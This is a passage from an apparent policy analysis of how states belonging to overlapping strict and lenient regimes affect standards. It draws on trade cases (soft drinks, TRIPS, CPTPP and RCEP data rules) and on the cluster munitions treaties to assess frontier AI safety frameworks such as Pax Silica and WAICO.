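In the model, every state has a policy level between 0 and 1 that it would choose if left alone. An institution sets a minimum level and rewards states that reach it. Moving up to the minimum lowers a state's payoff by the distance moved, so a state moves only if the reward is larger. If the minimum is 0.8 and the reward is 0.2, states that would otherwise be between 0.6 and 0.8 move up to 0.8, those already above 0.8 collect the reward without changing anything, and those below 0.6 don't move.

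If a second institution offers the same reward for a minimum of 0.4, the states that had climbed to 0.8 can drop back to their preferred levels and still collect the reward, while states between 0.2 and 0.4 climb to 0.4. Only the laxest institution then changes any state's behaviour. If states are spread evenly along the scale, the same number adjust as before, so Pratt's measure does not fall. It does fall if the laxest minimum is below 0.2, because fewer states start below that minimum.

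Pratt's measure is less reassuring for a dangerous technology, because improvement in lax states may not make up for backsliding in the states where the most capable models are developed or run, even if the total amount of adjustment stays the same.

The result changes when stricter institutions offer larger rewards. Pratt gives two reasons why they might. One is reciprocity, as in trade, where a deeper agreement opens more of the other members' markets. The other is signalling, as in election monitoring, where approval from a strict observer is worth more than approval from a lenient one. Neither applies to loans, since $20 million pays for the same project whoever lends it. In the model, several institutions are certain to bring more adjustment than one only if the strictest institution's reward exceeds the original institution's by more than the basic benefit that all of them offer.

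Pratt tested this on data from 1980 to 2015 by comparing countries that gained a new election-monitoring body with similar countries that did not. Election quality rose in the countries with the new body and stayed flat in the others. In a parallel test, access to another development bank had no discernible effect on economic regulation. The published version, *Value differentiation, policy change and cooperation in international regime complexes* (Pratt 2023), keeps the election case but replaces development banks with forest carbon offsets.

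The election result is encouraging but not conclusive. The data count the bodies a government could invite, which is weak evidence of which ones it did invite. New monitors may also appear in countries where politics is already opening up, and matching countries on income and recent history can only partly correct for that.

For AI, the effect of dual membership on standards depends largely on what membership provides. Access to advanced chips is like a loan, because the chips work equally well whether the supplier required strict tests or none. A safety certificate is more like an election observer's verdict, because foreign customers have little reason to value one that every model receives.

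### How a strict rule spreads

Market access can make a strict rule hard to avoid. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in the 1990s, after the state's strict limits on car emissions. Manufacturers had to meet those limits to sell in California, and once they had paid to do so, they had less reason to oppose similar rules elsewhere. Some had reason to support them, because the rules would burden competitors that had not yet adapted. This process can make strict rules hard to reverse, because companies that once fought them gain an interest in keeping them.

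The legal scholar Anu Bradford later described a Brussels effect, through which EU rules spread even without agreements with other governments. She gives five conditions for it. The market must be large, and its authorities must be willing to write strict rules and able to enforce them. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. Finally, following one standard everywhere must be cheaper for companies than making different versions.

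The last condition often decides whether standards ratchet up or fragment. A developer that trains one model for the whole world may test it to the strictest standard before release, because testing it again for each country adds expense but little safety. If one country restricts what a chatbot may tell users, however, the developer can add a filter for that country alone.

Governments also use market access deliberately. Raustiala and Victor write that the United States pushed its patent rules through the trade talks because developing countries wanted access to markets. Membership in the new trade organisation was hard to obtain, so those countries could not easily accept the trade benefits while refusing the patent rules. The United States did not get all it wanted on plant genes, but it transformed intellectual property protection more broadly.

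A strict rule can also spread through a most-favoured-nation clause, which requires a state to extend to all members any advantage it grants to one. Under the clause in TRIPS, a member that promises stronger patent protection to one partner must generally offer it to the nationals of every other member. Later agreements between smaller groups are not exempt, so each can raise protection for the nationals of all members. Such a clause can also spread concessions that weaken a standard. If a state agreed to admit one partner's AI models without tests, other partners covered by the clause could demand the same treatment.

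Imitation is a less forceful route. Alter and Meunier cite Stephanie Hofmann's finding that the European Union largely modelled its defence policy on NATO because NATO was what most of the officials knew. Overlapping regimes encourage copying because the same official or office often represents a country in several of them. A diplomat who has learned one regime's incident-reporting form might well propose it in the other. But officials can copy a weak standard as easily as a strong one, so imitation brings rules closer without necessarily making them stricter.

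Reputation may add some pressure to keep the stricter promise. Christina Davis, another contributor to Alter and Meunier's symposium, suggests that a state with many overlapping commitments has more to lose by breaking any one of them, because its other partners will notice. Alter and Meunier also accept that an alternative regime may instead make an inconvenient obligation easier to abandon. Both effects can occur in the same state if it cares more about some partners than others.

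### How rules split

A dual member can avoid choosing between the two regimes' rules by applying the stricter one only where it has to. For example, it might require independent tests only in data centres that use American chips. This is called ring-fencing, and it works only if somebody can keep the two sides apart at a reasonable cost.

The international gene banks tried to apply two access standards to their collections and could not sustain them. These seed collections, run by a network of crop research centres called CGIAR, were open to everyone until the biodiversity convention of 1992 supported states' claims over their plants. CGIAR then tried keeping samples gathered before 1992 open and regulating access to later ones. This was expensive and very complicated, because a modern crop variety can descend from dozens of strains with different origins and dates. After about a decade,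 governments replaced the split with a treaty that created a shared pool of 35 food crops and 29 feed crops. Companies that sell products made from the pool must pay a percentage of their profits into a common fund.

Ring-fencing should be easier for a data centre, which has a known location and owner, than for a model's weights, which thieves can copy. Models trained on the outputs of other models could raise the same problem as the gene banks, because someone would have to trace their ancestry.

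Drafters sometimes build the separation into the text with a savings clause, which makes one treaty yield to another. Negotiators of a 2000 protocol on trade in genetically modified organisms spent much of their effort on one to protect WTO rules. Lawyers still disagree about whether such clauses settle conflicts or only postpone them.

An exclusivity rule splits standards by state instead of by activity. Each government follows one set of rules throughout its territory, and the two sets persist in separate blocs, so it is clear which rules apply where. But a state that must choose will compare the two regimes as whole packages, and the stricter one may have to lower its requirements to keep that state as a member.

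An agreed ranking of the regimes can prevent both kinds of split. Several Asian governments, for example, made most lending from their regional financial crisis fund depend on a programme from the International Monetary Fund, so a borrower cannot easily use the regional fund to escape the IMF's conditions. Pax Silica and WAICO have no such ranking, and neither sponsor is likely to accept one that puts the other first.

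### A worked example

Suppose a state gains 10 (in arbitrary units) from membership in a strict regime. A lenient regime would give it 5, and obeying the lenient rules costs 1. Let *c* be the cost of obeying the strict rules. How high can the strict regime push *c* before the state does better without it?

With no rival regime, the state gets 10 − *c* if it joins and nothing if it stays out, so it joins as long as *c* is no more than 10.

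Now suppose the lenient regime exists and the state must choose between the two. Membership in the lenient regime is worth 5 − 1 = 4, so the state will join the strict regime only if membership there is worth at least 4. This requires 10 − *c* ≥ 4, so the strictest standard the strict regime can set falls by 4 units, to a cost of 6, even if the state never joins the lenient regime.

If the state may join both regimes, the result depends on how much their benefits overlap. The overlap might be large, for instance if both offer computing power and the state can use only a limited amount. If the joint gain is 11 and obeying the strict rules automatically satisfies the lenient ones, the state's only cost is *c*. It then compares 11 − *c* with the 4 it would get from the lenient regime alone, so the highest cost it would accept is 7.

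If the benefits are instead independent, they add up to 15. The condition becomes 15 − *c* ≥ 4, so the strict regime can demand as much as 11, which is 1 more than it could demand with no rival. The state can accept the extra 1 because obeying the strict rules saves it the 1 it would otherwise spend on the lenient ones.

The saving disappears if the two regimes require separate work, such as two audits in different formats. The state's burden under dual membership is then *c* + 1. The ceiling drops from 7 to 6 when the joint gain is small, which is no better for the strict regime than a forced choice, and from 11 to 10 when the benefits are separate, which is no better than having no rival.

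These figures are ceilings. The strict regime's members may ask for less, either because they don't want a stricter rule themselves or because they want to attract states that gain less from joining. In the example, an exclusivity rule never raises the ceiling and usually lowers it. The strict regime's sponsor might still want one if dual membership harmed it in ways the figures omit, such as by leaking its technology.

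The most serious omission is undetected cheating, because the calculation assumes that a state either obeys the strict rules or loses the benefit. Suppose instead that a state can pretend to obey them, with no downside unless inspectors catch it. They catch it half the time, and it then loses the strict regime's benefit and falls back on the lenient regime, if there is one. Suppose also that the state always obeys the lenient rules when it belongs to the lenient regime.

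With no rival, cheating is worth 5 on average, half of the full 10. Honesty is worth 10 − *c*, so the state obeys only if *c* is 5 or less. If it has to choose between the regimes, a cheat gets either 10 or the fallback of 4, which averages 7, so the state obeys only if *c* is 3 or less. With dual membership and a joint gain of 11, a cheat gets 10 if it escapes detection (11 minus the 1 it spends on the lenient rules) and 4 if it does not. Cheating again averages 7, but honesty is worth 11 − *c*, so the limit on *c* is 4. With a joint gain of 15, cheating averages 9 and the limit is 6.

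| Situation | Highest cost the state will bear if inspectors catch all cheating | If inspectors catch half of it |
|---|---|---|
| No rival regime | 10 | 5 |
| Rival exists, state must choose | 6 | 3 |
| Both allowed, joint gain of 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Both allowed, gains add up to 15 | 11 | 6 |

Weak inspection lowers the strict regime's ceiling more than an exclusive rival does. The ceiling falls from 10 to 6 when a rival appears and the state must choose, but to 5 when inspectors miss half of all cheating. If inspectors caught no cheating, the strict regime could not get a dual member to do more than the lenient regime already required. Readers might not see any of this in the text of the rule. If there is no rival, inspectors miss half of all cheating and the strict rule costs 9 to follow, the state would gain 1 by complying and an average of 5 by cheating, so it would sign and then cheat.

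The example also treats the gains as fixed, although the value of a safety rule depends on how many other states obey it. If enough states cheat, those that comply gain less from membership and may leave. An accident with a frontier model could also injure people in countries that belong to neither regime, and no government in the example takes them into account.

### How to tell the outcomes apart

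Identifying these effects in real cases requires separating the text of a rule from compliance with it. The number of members is a third measure. It is the easiest to obtain but also the easiest to misread, because a regime can attract states by relaxing its rules.

| Outcome | Text of the rule | Observance | Number of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion | Looser or vaguer, or no change | Falls towards the lenient rule if the text stays the same; may look better if the text loosens | May rise |
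| Ratchet | Strict wording appears in the lenient regime or in dual members' own laws | Keeps up with the stricter text | Steady or rising |
| Fragmentation | Two different rules persist | Varies by partner, facility or activity | States sort into blocs, or dual members keep both rules |
| No change | Same as before | Follows the trend in comparable states with one membership | Could go either way |

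Because treaties can be shallow, as Downs and colleagues point out, a 95% compliance rate could be good or bad news, depending on what states would have done with no rule. Pratt therefore measures how far states move from the policy they would otherwise have chosen. Nobody can observe that policy directly, so researchers usually use a difference-in-differences comparison. They take the change in states that joined a second regime and subtract the change over the same period in similar states that did not.

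A simple comparison of dual members with other states would be misleading, because lax states may be the ones that join both regimes. A government that never meant to obey the strict rule loses little by accepting a contradictory one. Dual members would then have worse records even if the second membership had no effect. The comparison could also be biased in favor of dual members, if only states with capable administrations can manage two sets of obligations.

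Researchers have already disagreed about this problem in the case of the IMF. An earlier study by Beth Simmons found that states that accepted Article VIII of the IMF's treaty, which includes a duty not to restrict current payments abroad, tended to comply. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen*, argued that much of this compliance reflected the kind of state that accepts the article, and that the legal commitment itself added little. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply defending the original study, disputed the statistical method and argued that a treaty can both attract law-abiding states and restrain them after they join. That seems right in principle, but researchers still have to work out how much of a dual member's record predates its second membership.

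Difference-in-differences deals with part of this, because it allows dual members to start from a worse position. But it assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the second regime, and bargaining can break that assumption. If a state wins a concession by threatening to join a rival, its conduct may change before it joins, in which case the baseline already includes part of the effect. The concession may also apply to every member of the strict regime. The comparison states would then relax too, and the calculation could show no effect even though dual membership had weakened the whole regime. Only a comparison of the rule's text before and after the threat would reveal the change.

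## What happened when states joined overlapping trade agreements?

Trade has the longest record of governments following several sets of rules at once. Most members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) also belong to regional or bilateral agreements covering the same goods. In the cases below, joining a second agreement did not loosen the text of the first, and in intellectual property it helped tighten standards. The parallel with AI is limited, however, because WTO rules allow members to form free trade areas, so states do not have to choose between the agreements.

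### Choosing a court for its precedent

If a trading partner breaks a rule that appears in both a regional agreement and WTO agreements, the injured government can often choose where to complain. Busch (2007) argues in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* that the government considers both which panel is likelier to rule in its favour and where the precedent will be more useful later.

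Suppose a country exports steel to twenty markets, and a partner in a regional trade agreement puts an unlawful tariff on it. If several other markets impose the same tariff, a win at the WTO gives the exporter an argument against all of them. But if the exporter uses such tariffs itself, its other trading partners can use the ruling against it. It would then prefer a regional ruling, which matters only among that agreement's members, or no ruling at all. WTO precedents are not formally binding, but in 2008 its Appellate Body told panels to follow earlier rulings unless they had cogent reasons not to.

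Busch considers two North American disputes of the 1990s. When Canada taxed magazines that repackaged American editions for Canadian advertisers, the United States took the dispute to the WTO and won in 1997. When the United States raised tariffs on brooms in 1996, Mexico instead asked for a panel under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), although it argued that the tariffs broke the rules of both bodies. Both choices also have simpler explanations, so the cases illustrate Busch's theory better than they test it. NAFTA exempted cultural industries, which made it a poor forum for the magazine dispute. It also allowed Mexico to retaliate quickly over the brooms, and Mexico did so by taxing American wine, furniture and flat glass.

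Published disputes are also an unrepresentative sample of trade conflicts. Davis (2009) argues in *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy* that WTO limits on coercion outside the organisation lead governments to take the hardest issues to its negotiating rounds and courts, while they settle easier ones bilaterally. Studying only the litigation would therefore overstate how often overlapping agreements cause trouble.

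### The soft drinks case

The best-known conflict between the two courts began with a dispute over sugar. Davey and Sapir (2009), in *The Soft Drinks Case*, explain that Mexico believed NAFTA entitled it to sell its whole sugar surplus in the United States from 2000. The United States cited side letters from late in the negotiations that would have kept a cap on those sales. Mexico replied that ministers had never signed them. It asked for a NAFTA panel in 2000, but the member governments had never agreed on a roster of panellists, so Mexico could not form a panel without American cooperation, which it did not get.

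In January 2002 Mexico imposed a 20% tax on soft drinks containing any sweetener except cane sugar. The tax ended almost all American exports of high-fructose corn syrup to Mexico. The United States complained to the WTO, whose rules forbid taxes that protect domestic products from imports.

Mexico barely defended the tax itself. It argued that the WTO panel should leave the case to a NAFTA panel, which alone could hear the whole dispute, and that the tax was a lawful way to make the United States keep its NAFTA promises. The panel rejected both arguments, and so did the appeal judges in *Mexico* (WTO Appellate Body, 2006). They held that a panel cannot decline a case because another court might be more suitable, since a member with a valid complaint is entitled to a ruling. They also found no basis for WTO judges to decide whether the United States had broken NAFTA. A state therefore could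 not excuse its breach of one agreement by pointing to its partner's breach of another.

The Appellate Body did not say whether it would honour a clause under which a government that takes a dispute to one forum gives up the other. NAFTA had such a clause for certain disputes, but Mexico accepted that nobody had triggered it. Pauwelyn and Salles (2009), in *Forum Shopping before International Tribunals*, argue that the Appellate Body should honour these clauses, and that states should write them into their treaties, because no higher court exists to reconcile contradictory rulings. They disclose that one of them had drafted a brief for the Mexican sugar industry in the case. Davey and Sapir see a drawback, because when two members take a WTO matter elsewhere, the other members lose their right to be heard on rules that affect everyone.

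Mexico and the United States reached a deal on sweeteners in July 2006, four months after the ruling, and Mexico removed the tax in January 2007. From 2008 the two countries traded sweeteners without tariffs or quotas, but a 2014 agreement again limited Mexican sugar sales. No NAFTA panel ruled on Mexico's claim.

Neither agreement's text changed, and the dispute played out through forum shopping. In practice, the commitment with stronger enforcement prevailed, because the United States could get a binding ruling on the soft drinks tax, while Mexico's claim depended on a court that the United States could stall. But breaking WTO rules may have helped Mexico. It got a negotiated settlement after four years of doing so, and it had told the judges that the tax was what finally made the United States pay attention.

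### How a bilateral promise reaches every member

Overlapping trade agreements ratcheted up intellectual property protection. TRIPS, the WTO's intellectual property agreement, sets minimum standards, and Article 1.1 lets members protect patents and copyrights more strongly. Under the most-favoured-nation rule in Article 4, a member that gives one country's nationals stronger protection must extend it "immediately and unconditionally" to the nationals of all other members. The WTO's agreement on goods exempts free trade areas from its version of this rule, while TRIPS exempts only certain older agreements and a few narrower cases.

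For example, in its free trade agreement with the United States, signed in October 2000, Jordan promised to extend a patent's life if regulators had delayed the product's launch. A French company with a Jordanian patent can claim the same extension, although France gave Jordan nothing in return. But a country that made no such promise, such as Egypt, has no new duty, and the United States would have to negotiate with it to create one. Article 4 thus lets more companies benefit from a promise but doesn't require more governments to keep it.

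American and European negotiators raised intellectual property standards country by country. *Bilateralism in Intellectual Property*, a paper Drahos wrote in 2001 for Oxfam's campaign for cheaper medicines, describes the process as a global ratchet. When negotiators met resistance in one body, they moved to another. Each new agreement allowed stricter protection but did not let members fall below existing standards, so standards could only rise. Once enough countries had accepted a higher standard bilaterally, it became the practical starting point for the next WTO round. The most-favoured-nation rule speeds this up, because the European Union gets whatever protection the United States wins, and vice versa.

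Nicaragua accepted stricter intellectual property rules than TRIPS required while under trade pressure from the United States. The two countries signed an investment treaty in July 1995 on condition that Nicaragua also sign an agreement on intellectual property. When those talks dragged on, the US trade office put Nicaragua on one of its watch lists in April 1997. Nicaragua signed in January 1998 and promised to put the new rules into effect by July 1999, six months before TRIPS would have required it to meet the lower, multilateral standard. Its preferential access to the American market was worth $135 million in 1997, and an American industry group had already petitioned for Nicaragua to lose it. Drahos can only infer that this threat influenced the outcome, but the inference seems reasonable.

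*The Global IP Upward Ratchet, Anti-Counterfeiting and Piracy Enforcement Efforts* (Sell, 2010) reports the same pattern a decade later. The advocates of stronger protection had always treated TRIPS as "a floor, not a ceiling", and when they suffered setbacks in multilateral bodies they turned to a campaign against counterfeiting and piracy. Abbott, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that the TRIPS standards should survive whatever happens to the WTO, because national laws and other trade agreements have absorbed them so thoroughly.

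Intellectual property rules kept getting stricter only while a powerful government pushed for them. In 2012 the European Parliament rejected the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, a product of the campaign Sell describes, and it never took effect. In 2007 Democrats in Congress made the Bush administration soften the drug-patent terms in its agreements with Peru, Colombia and Panama. When the United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership in 2017, the remaining eleven countries suspended about twenty of its provisions, roughly half of them on intellectual property.

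Washington pushed harder on some issues than on others. The Jordan agreement has long, detailed provisions on patents and copyright, but on labour standards each side only undertakes to "strive to ensure" that its laws meet international norms. The two governments and the market access were the same for both issues, but the rule was strict where a major American industry wanted a strict rule and soft elsewhere. A state with links to both AI camps is unlikely to adopt strict frontier safety standards through this mechanism unless a government that controls something it needs asks for them.

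### Stricter rules and the price of medicines

The TRIPS ratchet made the rules stricter, but many governments and health campaigners think it made them worse. A patent lets one company control the price of a drug for twenty years from the application date. This rewards research, but patents in a small, poor country add little to the worldwide incentive to invent drugs, and the country still pays the higher price. Before TRIPS, most developing countries therefore refused to grant patents on medicines, but by 2005 all but the poorest had to grant them.

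Later bilateral agreements added further obligations on drug patents. *Patents, Trade, and Medicines* (Shadlen, Sampat and Kapczynski, 2020) examines 13 American trade agreements with 19 countries for provisions that could delay cheaper generic drugs. Most require longer patents to make up for official delays, and the agreements from the 2000s require health regulators to consider patents before approving a generic. Five require patents on new uses of old drugs, and three restrict compulsory licensing, which allows a government to have a patented drug made without the patent owner's consent.

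Many of these agreements also require data exclusivity. A generic manufacturer normally relies on the original company's clinical trials to show that the drug works. Data exclusivity bars regulators from using those results for a set number of years, so the generic manufacturer must repeat the trials or wait, even if no patent protects the drug.

The evidence on drug prices is mixed. Shadlen and colleagues cite two studies that found higher prices in Jordan after its trade agreement with the United States, and one with similar results in Guatemala. But a study by Thomas Bollyky, covering more countries over a longer period, found little effect on drug prices or spending. Shadlen and colleagues think it was too early to tell. In countries that first allowed drug patents because of TRIPS, only applications filed from 1995 onwards counted, so the earliest of these patents expired in 2015. Before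 then, a promise to extend patents could not have kept generic versions of those drugs off the market. Researchers looking for the effects of a second membership may need to wait decades, depending on when the rule begins to have an effect.

In 2006 a World Health Organization commission recommended that bilateral trade agreements not seek extra intellectual property protection that could reduce access to medicines. Drahos wanted to go further, with developing countries jointly vetoing higher standards and the TRIPS council enforcing a maximum level of protection. The objection to stricter standards applies to frontier safety too, since an audit rule that only the largest companies can afford may not make models safer. Patent rules differ in that stricter ones mostly move money from patients to inventors, while a good safety test also protects people who never use the model.

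### Two sets of data rules in Asia

Australia, Brunei, Japan, Malaysia, New Zealand, Singapore and Vietnam belong to two large trade agreements with parallel rules on moving data across borders. One is the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which eleven countries formed from the Trans-Pacific Partnership after the United States withdrew, and which Britain has since joined. The other is the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), which has 15 members, including China.

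The basic promises are nearly identical. Governments must let companies send data abroad for business purposes and may not make them keep their computers in the country as a condition of doing business there. The exceptions differ:

| | CPTPP (Articles 14.11 and 14.13) | RCEP (Articles 12.14 and 12.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions for public policy | Allowed if they do not discriminate unfairly and go no further than the aim requires | Allowed if they do not discriminate unfairly; the government imposing them decides whether they are necessary |
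| Restrictions for security | A general exception covers what a government considers necessary | The same, and other members may not dispute it |
| Enforcement | Panels can hear disputes | The agreement's panels cannot hear disputes over the chapter |

Like RCEP, CPTPP largely lets each government judge for itself whether the security exception applies, so the two agreements differ less on security than commentators sometimes suggest. They differ more on public policy, where a CPTPP panel can review whether a government could have achieved its aim with a milder rule, while RCEP leaves that judgment to the government.

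A state that obeys CPTPP also obeys RCEP, because RCEP permits restrictions without requiring any. RCEP also affirms its members' existing obligations under other agreements and provides for consultation if they find an inconsistency. States in both agreements would be tempted to follow the looser one and ignore the stricter one in practice.

Vietnam comes closest to doing so. Its cybersecurity law required companies that handle Vietnamese users' data online to store it in Vietnam, which is hard to reconcile with CPTPP. But the law passed in June 2018, more than two years before RCEP was signed, so RCEP cannot have caused it. Other CPTPP members agreed in side letters not to bring disputes over the law for five years, until January 2024, and RCEP gave Vietnam its own five-year grace period. A 2022 decree narrowed the rule for foreign companies, which now have to store data locally only in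 certain sectors, and only after the authorities have found that someone used the service to break the law and the company has failed to cooperate. CPTPP and lobbying by foreign companies may both have contributed to that change. No CPTPP government is publicly known to have brought a case since the side letters' five-year period ended.

The other six did not use RCEP's wider exceptions to stop data from leaving. Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Singapore let personal data leave under various safeguards. Australia keeps its national health records in the country, but under a 2012 law that predates both agreements. Malaysia relaxed its rule in 2025, replacing a system of officially approved destinations with a test of whether the destination offers comparable protection. Brunei issued its first general data protection order the same year. Singapore concluded digital agreements stricter than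 CPTPP the year it signed RCEP, one with Australia and another with Chile and New Zealand.

These states also wrote their laws for all companies, with no separate rules for Chinese ones. They could have limited the stricter promise to CPTPP partners by allowing free data transfers to them and blocking transfers to China, but running two systems for the same data would have been awkward. The treaties are therefore fragmented, since two separate texts remain in place, but the second membership had no clear effect on domestic practice. Indonesia's experience supports this reading, because it relaxed its data storage rules for private companies in 2019, when it belonged to neither agreement, so the regional trend did not depend on either one.

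CPTPP, the stricter of the two agreements, became more useful in 2026. WTO members had promised each other since 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads, but their 14th ministerial conference ended without a deal to renew the promise. *Trade Agreements & IP* points out that most members had already given up such duties in other agreements. CPTPP bans them outright between its members, while RCEP only commits its members to their current practice, which they may adjust in line with later WTO decisions. CPTPP therefore still bars the seven states in both agreements from charging duties on one another's transmissions, even though the global promise has lapsed.

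### Genetically modified crops

A different split can appear when only one side of a dispute belongs to both regimes. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO that the European Communities, as the EU was known there, had stopped approving genetically modified crops. The Europeans relied partly on the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which allows a country to refuse imports of living modified organisms when the science on their risks is uncertain. The WTO's agreement on food and plant safety normally requires a risk assessment but allows some provisional measures.

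In its 2006 report, known as *EC–Biotech*, the panel did not let the protocol shape its reading of WTO law. Under the Vienna Convention, judges must consider other rules "applicable in the relations between the parties". The panel read "the parties" as all parties to the treaty being interpreted, here every WTO member. Many members, including all three complainants, had not joined the protocol. The panel left open what it would do if all the governments in a dispute had joined. It found that Europe's general freeze had caused undue delay, and that bans in six member states lacked a proper risk assessment. It did not rule on whether the crops were safe.

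The International Law Commission objected in its 2006 report on fragmentation that this reading would cut large treaties off from the rest of international law. The more members a treaty has, the less likely it is that all of them have also joined another one.

European practice changed only in part. The EU had already resumed approving genetically modified products in 2004, and it settled with Canada in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, but a 2015 EU law gave member states new powers to ban the cultivation of approved crops. The result was again fragmentation, because each court applies its own treaty and considers the other only if the membership matches. A state that refused an untested AI model under a safety treaty could face the same problem if the exporter's government had joined only a trade agreement.

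### What trade has that the AI frameworks lack

All these cases depended on institutions that neither Pax Silica nor WAICO has built. WTO members accept the jurisdiction of its panels when they join, which is why Mexico could not stop a panel from hearing the soft drinks case. The system has weakened since 2006 because the United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. A losing government can now stall a ruling by appealing it. Pax Silica's declaration provides no court, and WAICO has no known penalties.

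Trade agreements also give governments something to withdraw. If the loser of a WTO case does not comply, the organisation can authorise the winner to raise tariffs. This works because each side opened its markets in exchange for the other doing the same, and either can withdraw roughly as much access as it has lost. Members of the AI frameworks have made no such exchange. The United States can withhold chips, as it could once threaten to withdraw Nicaragua's trade preferences, but it has not tied chip access to any promise by its partners to test frontier models. Neither founding text is known to contain a most-favoured-nation rule.

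Even a well-equipped AI regime would need a different remedy from the one used in trade. A government can answer an unlawful tariff with its own tariff and leave its exporters roughly compensated. But if a partner ran a dangerous model without the tests it promised, the government would only add to the danger by dropping its own tests. It would have to impose a different kind of penalty, such as restricting the partner's access to chips or markets.

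## What happened when states joined both strict and lenient arms treaties?

States that joined a strict arms treaty have mostly kept to it, even when they also belonged to a forum with weaker rules. States that belonged to both forums stopped the lenient one from adopting any rule on cluster munitions. Six withdrawals from strict treaties took effect in 2025 and 2026, but all were by countries bordering Russia, and a military threat explains them better than a rival forum does. Arms treaties resemble frontier safety rules more than trade agreements do, because a weapon, like a dangerous AI model, can injure people in countries that had no say in it.

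### How cluster munitions came to have two forums

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that scatters smaller explosives over a wide area. Many of these fail to go off and can kill civilians decades later. The obvious place to regulate cluster munitions was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), because the main producers belonged to it. This 1980 treaty has separate protocols for particular weapons, but its members can add new ones only by consensus. In November 2006, a few months after Israel had used cluster munitions extensively in Lebanon, 26 states asked for a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. The conference refused, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, a research project run by campaigners against these weapons.

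Norway then started separate talks, which produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008. It bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of nearly all such weapons. The United States had opposed CCW negotiations but asked for them in 2007. *Cluster munitions and the CCW*, by the British campaign group Article 36, describes this as a reaction to Norway's initiative. If so, the strict talks had already led the largest producers to offer more than they otherwise would have.

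### The 2011 draft protocol

The United Nations' *Draft Protocol on cluster munitions* (2011), the chair's June text, would have required states to stop using all cluster munitions made before 1980 and begin destroying them. States could have kept newer ones if each of the small explosives inside had at least one safeguard, such as a self-destruct mechanism. A state that couldn't meet this condition at once could have delayed the ban on using and keeping newer weapons without safeguards for eight years, and then for up to four more, as long as a senior commander or a political authority approved their use. The protocol would not have applied to weapons that left no more than 1% of their explosives undetonated. It would also have required states to clear contaminated land, help victims and report every year.

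One clause of the protocol preserved the rights and obligations of the 2008 convention's members, so the protocol would not have loosened any dual member's duties. These members were arguing about how it would affect other states' behaviour.

The draft improved a little during the review conference in Geneva that November. Under the United Nations' revised draft of 23 November, a state that had deferred compliance could have used the newer weapons without safeguards only to defend its territory or honour existing security agreements. The state would also have had to withdraw weapons more than 40 years old from service unless tests showed they were reliable.

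### Why members of both forums blocked it

Of the 119 countries that had joined the CCW, 76 had also joined the ban on cluster munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *CCW Review Conference Fails to Reach Consensus on Weak Cluster Munitions Protocol*. These 76 split over the draft CCW protocol. Norway, Austria and Mexico led the opposition, while France argued for the draft, and Australia and Germany were willing to work with it. The United Kingdom had earlier expressed some support but, according to Article 36's *CCW Review Conference ends with rejection of US-backed proposal for Protocol*, said nothing in the official sessions. Ireland's government told its parliament that it had been ready to negotiate a protocol compatible with the ban (Oireachtas, 2012).

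The opponents feared that the protocol would make cluster munitions respectable again. Alexander Kmentt, Austria's director of arms control, told Arms Control Today (*Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails*) that the draft asked the ban's members for a "seal of approval for continued use". Human Rights Watch, which led the campaigners, warned in *Cluster Bombs* (2011) that the protocol would set a precedent, because states had never before agreed to an instrument weaker than an existing one on the same subject.

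They also doubted that the protocol would change much. Human Rights Watch told the conference that most of the pre-1980 weapons had reached the end of their shelf life or soon would, so armies would have to retire them anyway. American policy since 2008 had already been to stop using weapons with a failure rate above 1% after 2018, and to require a commander's approval to use them until then. If they were right, the protocol would have been a shallow treaty of the kind Downs and colleagues described, easy to obey because it required little new.

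On the last afternoon, 25 November, the United States responded to the objection that the draft authorised the use of cluster munitions. It proposed deleting the rules on use, which would have left a protocol on stockpiles, transfers and clearance. The United Nations' *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011) shows that members of the ban disagreed about this proposal. France's ambassador, Eric Danon, called it a genuine and important concession. Costa Rica, speaking for 50 states, replied that the protocol would no longer regulate any form of use. The conference failed to reach consensus and dropped the draft.

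Supporters argued that the protocol would cover far more weapons than the ban. Danon said it would have affected four to five times as many as the ban alone. India said the producers it would cover held more than 85% of the world's cluster munitions. Ukraine said it would have had to give up over 60% of its 700,000 tons, and the United States spoke of more than 2 million weapons. Israel's delegate argued that opponents were making the wrong comparison, since states outside the ban had no specific rule on cluster munitions and would still have none if the draft failed. Even Denmark, one of the 50, said that letting the effort fail to protect the ban would be in no one's interests.

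The 50 states could block the protocol only because the CCW requires consensus. A similar group inside WAICO might not be able to block a standard, because the WAICO Council can fall back on a two-thirds vote. If all 38 signatories became members and voted, 13 would have to vote against a weak testing standard to stop it.

### What became of the stockpiles

Mines Action Canada (2026) reports no confirmed use, production or transfer of cluster munitions by any state since it joined the ban. Forty-two members have destroyed 1.49 million of the weapons, the last of them in 2023. *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (Cluster Munition Coalition, 2025) reports that no one has formally proposed reopening discussion of the weapons in the CCW since 2011.

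The United States stayed outside the ban and did not maintain the voluntary restraint it had promised to continue. The Pentagon abandoned its 2018 deadline in November 2017, and between July 2023 and October 2024 the United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine. Some of them passed through Germany, a member of the ban.

The draft protocol would probably have prohibited those transfers if the United States had ratified it. The deferral period did not cover transfers, and the Pentagon put the failure rate of the shells it sent at up to 2.35%, well above the 1% exemption. Older American artillery shells also mostly lack the safeguards on the draft's list. The protocol would have restricted use much less. If it had taken effect in 2013, a state that took the full 12 years could have kept firing newer weapons without safeguards until 2025, three years into the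 war in Ukraine. With the American amendments, it would not have limited use at all. The critics were therefore right that blocking the protocol did harm, but less than the 85% figure suggests.

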